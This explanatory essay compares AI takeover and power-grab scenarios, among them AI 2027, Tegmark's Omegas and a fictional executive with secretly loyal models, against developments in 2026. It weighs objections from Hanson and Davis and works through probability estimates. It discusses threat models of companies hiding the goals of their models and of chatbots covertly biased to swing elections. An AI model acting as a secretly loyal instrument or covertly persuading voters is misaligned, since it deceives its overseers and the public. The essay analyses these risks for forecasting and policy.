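In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, warns that one to three companies could take all the jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret. He also thinks subtly biased chatbots could swing elections undetected. So far the evidence supports this only for very close elections, because covert persuasion by chatbots has had little effect on opinion.

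### How the scenarios compare with 2026

Of the published scenarios, the Omega Team's lead over its rivals looks least like what happened. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is closer to the three to nine months in *AI 2027*, and perhaps shorter.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (April 2026) said developers had probably been releasing their more recent models after a shorter period of internal use. That trend may since have reversed, because Anthropic paused new launches in November.

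Developers have also been much less secretive than the Omegas. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers by a model it hadn't released, and Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned pressures against secrecy that help to explain this, including the need to make money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. But of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release.

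Some scenarios suggest that a company could sell a weaker version of a model and keep the full one to itself. AI 2027 has the fictional company OpenBrain do this in July 2027. A company can also publicize one ability while keeping another secret. Mathematicians, for example, now know a lot about what unreleased models can prove, but nobody outside the companies knows how well the same models can plan a lobbying campaign.

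The US government got involved even earlier than in *AI 2027*. Anthropic briefed officials before it let any outsider use Claude Mythos Preview. But instead of uniting behind one company, the government tried to drive Anthropic out of military work and turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Kastner's executive would find it harder to get his rivals shut down if the armed forces wanted several suppliers.

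Developers also need far more revenue than the scenarios suggest. The Omegas pay for their first film with most of a day's earnings from Mechanical Turk. Anthropic needs roughly all of its current revenue to meet its purchase and lease commitments. A developer in that position can hold back its newest model for a while, but it has to keep selling good ones, which helps its customers and rivals keep up.

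None of this rules out a scenario set in 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* expects the largest changes to begin once AI does most AI research, and it treats its forecasts beyond 2026 as much less certain. As in the story, a real developer has held back a model that was unusually good at hacking, and employees have told journalists about unreleased models that worried them.

### Could one small team outgrow everyone else?

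The economist Robin Hanson thinks Tegmark's story begins with an unlikely event. The Omegas find a way to make an AI better at everything, without large amounts of hardware or data for each task, while no other team is remotely close. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of *Life 3.0*, Hanson writes that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads. He compares the Omegas' breakthrough with the point at which humans first acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and notes that humans still took roughly a million years to take over.

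Tegmark argues that if one team improved fast enough, others wouldn't have time to copy it. Hanson replies that this does little to show how likely such fast improvement is. He also doubts that an AI could become good at improving "intelligence" in general and then learn any particular skill quickly, because human students are bad at applying what they learn in one subject to another.

The strongest answer to Hanson is that a company might pull ahead without a secret discovery, by automating its research slightly earlier than competitors that use similar methods. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is researching algorithms at 25 times the normal speed in August 2027, while its Chinese competitor manages 10 times. At those speeds, OpenBrain's lead would grow each month by 15 months of ordinary progress. If the speeds were 2 and 1.5 times normal, it would grow by only half a month each month.

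The disagreement therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research, and on whether the leader's speed-up grows before others get the same help. At the speed-ups METR estimated in 2026, Hanson's expectation of modest leads looks sound. His doubts about general ability have held up less well, since one AI model can now write software, prove theorems and persuade voters. But developers took years to build such a model, whereas Prometheus learns to make films in a weekend.

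The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that even a much more intelligent system might not gain correspondingly more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse would be a better comparison.

Both objections apply more strongly to the Omegas than to Kastner's executive. He needs a lead of a few months and a government that shuts down his rivals for him, but he doesn't have to outproduce the world or defeat its armies.

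### What a scenario can be evidence for

Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as told, even though detailed stories often seem more likely than vague ones. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes this trade-off between detail and likelihood and says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. *AI 2027* also says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

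Kastner's story makes four main assumptions: developers can give models the goals they want, nobody can reliably check those goals, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive wants to take over. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%, and the plan would still have to work. But a chief executive could also seize power in ways the story doesn't cover, such as using exclusive access to the best models without making them secretly loyal.

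The team's estimate covers those other ways too. Its members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator at 2% to 20%, if no AI takes over first. With an even chance of avoiding an AI takeover, the overall chance would be 1% to 10%. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions, which would make it lower still. These are informed guesses, and they differ by a factor of ten within one team.

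A writer's past accuracy is useful evidence mainly about the kinds of events they predicted. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million and US limits on chip exports. That is a reason to take his forecasts of technology seriously, but it is weaker evidence on whether a chief executive could deceive a government, because there is no record of similar attempts that could be used to check such forecasts.

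Other scenarios test policies instead of predicting one future. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* varies whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In an ending called "silicon blackmail", a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. In another, a company makes a breakthrough, rivals hire away its researchers, and four months later a competitor has a model just as good.

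Some of its predictions have already failed. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI progress slowed markedly by late 2026, but instead an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A government can still use these scenarios to see which rules would help in several of them. For example, requiring developers to tell officials about models they use only internally would have kept Britain informed in *AI 2027*, and would also let a government see that a few companies were becoming too powerful to challenge. It would do little against Kastner's executive, because officials already know about his models but don't realise whom they serve.
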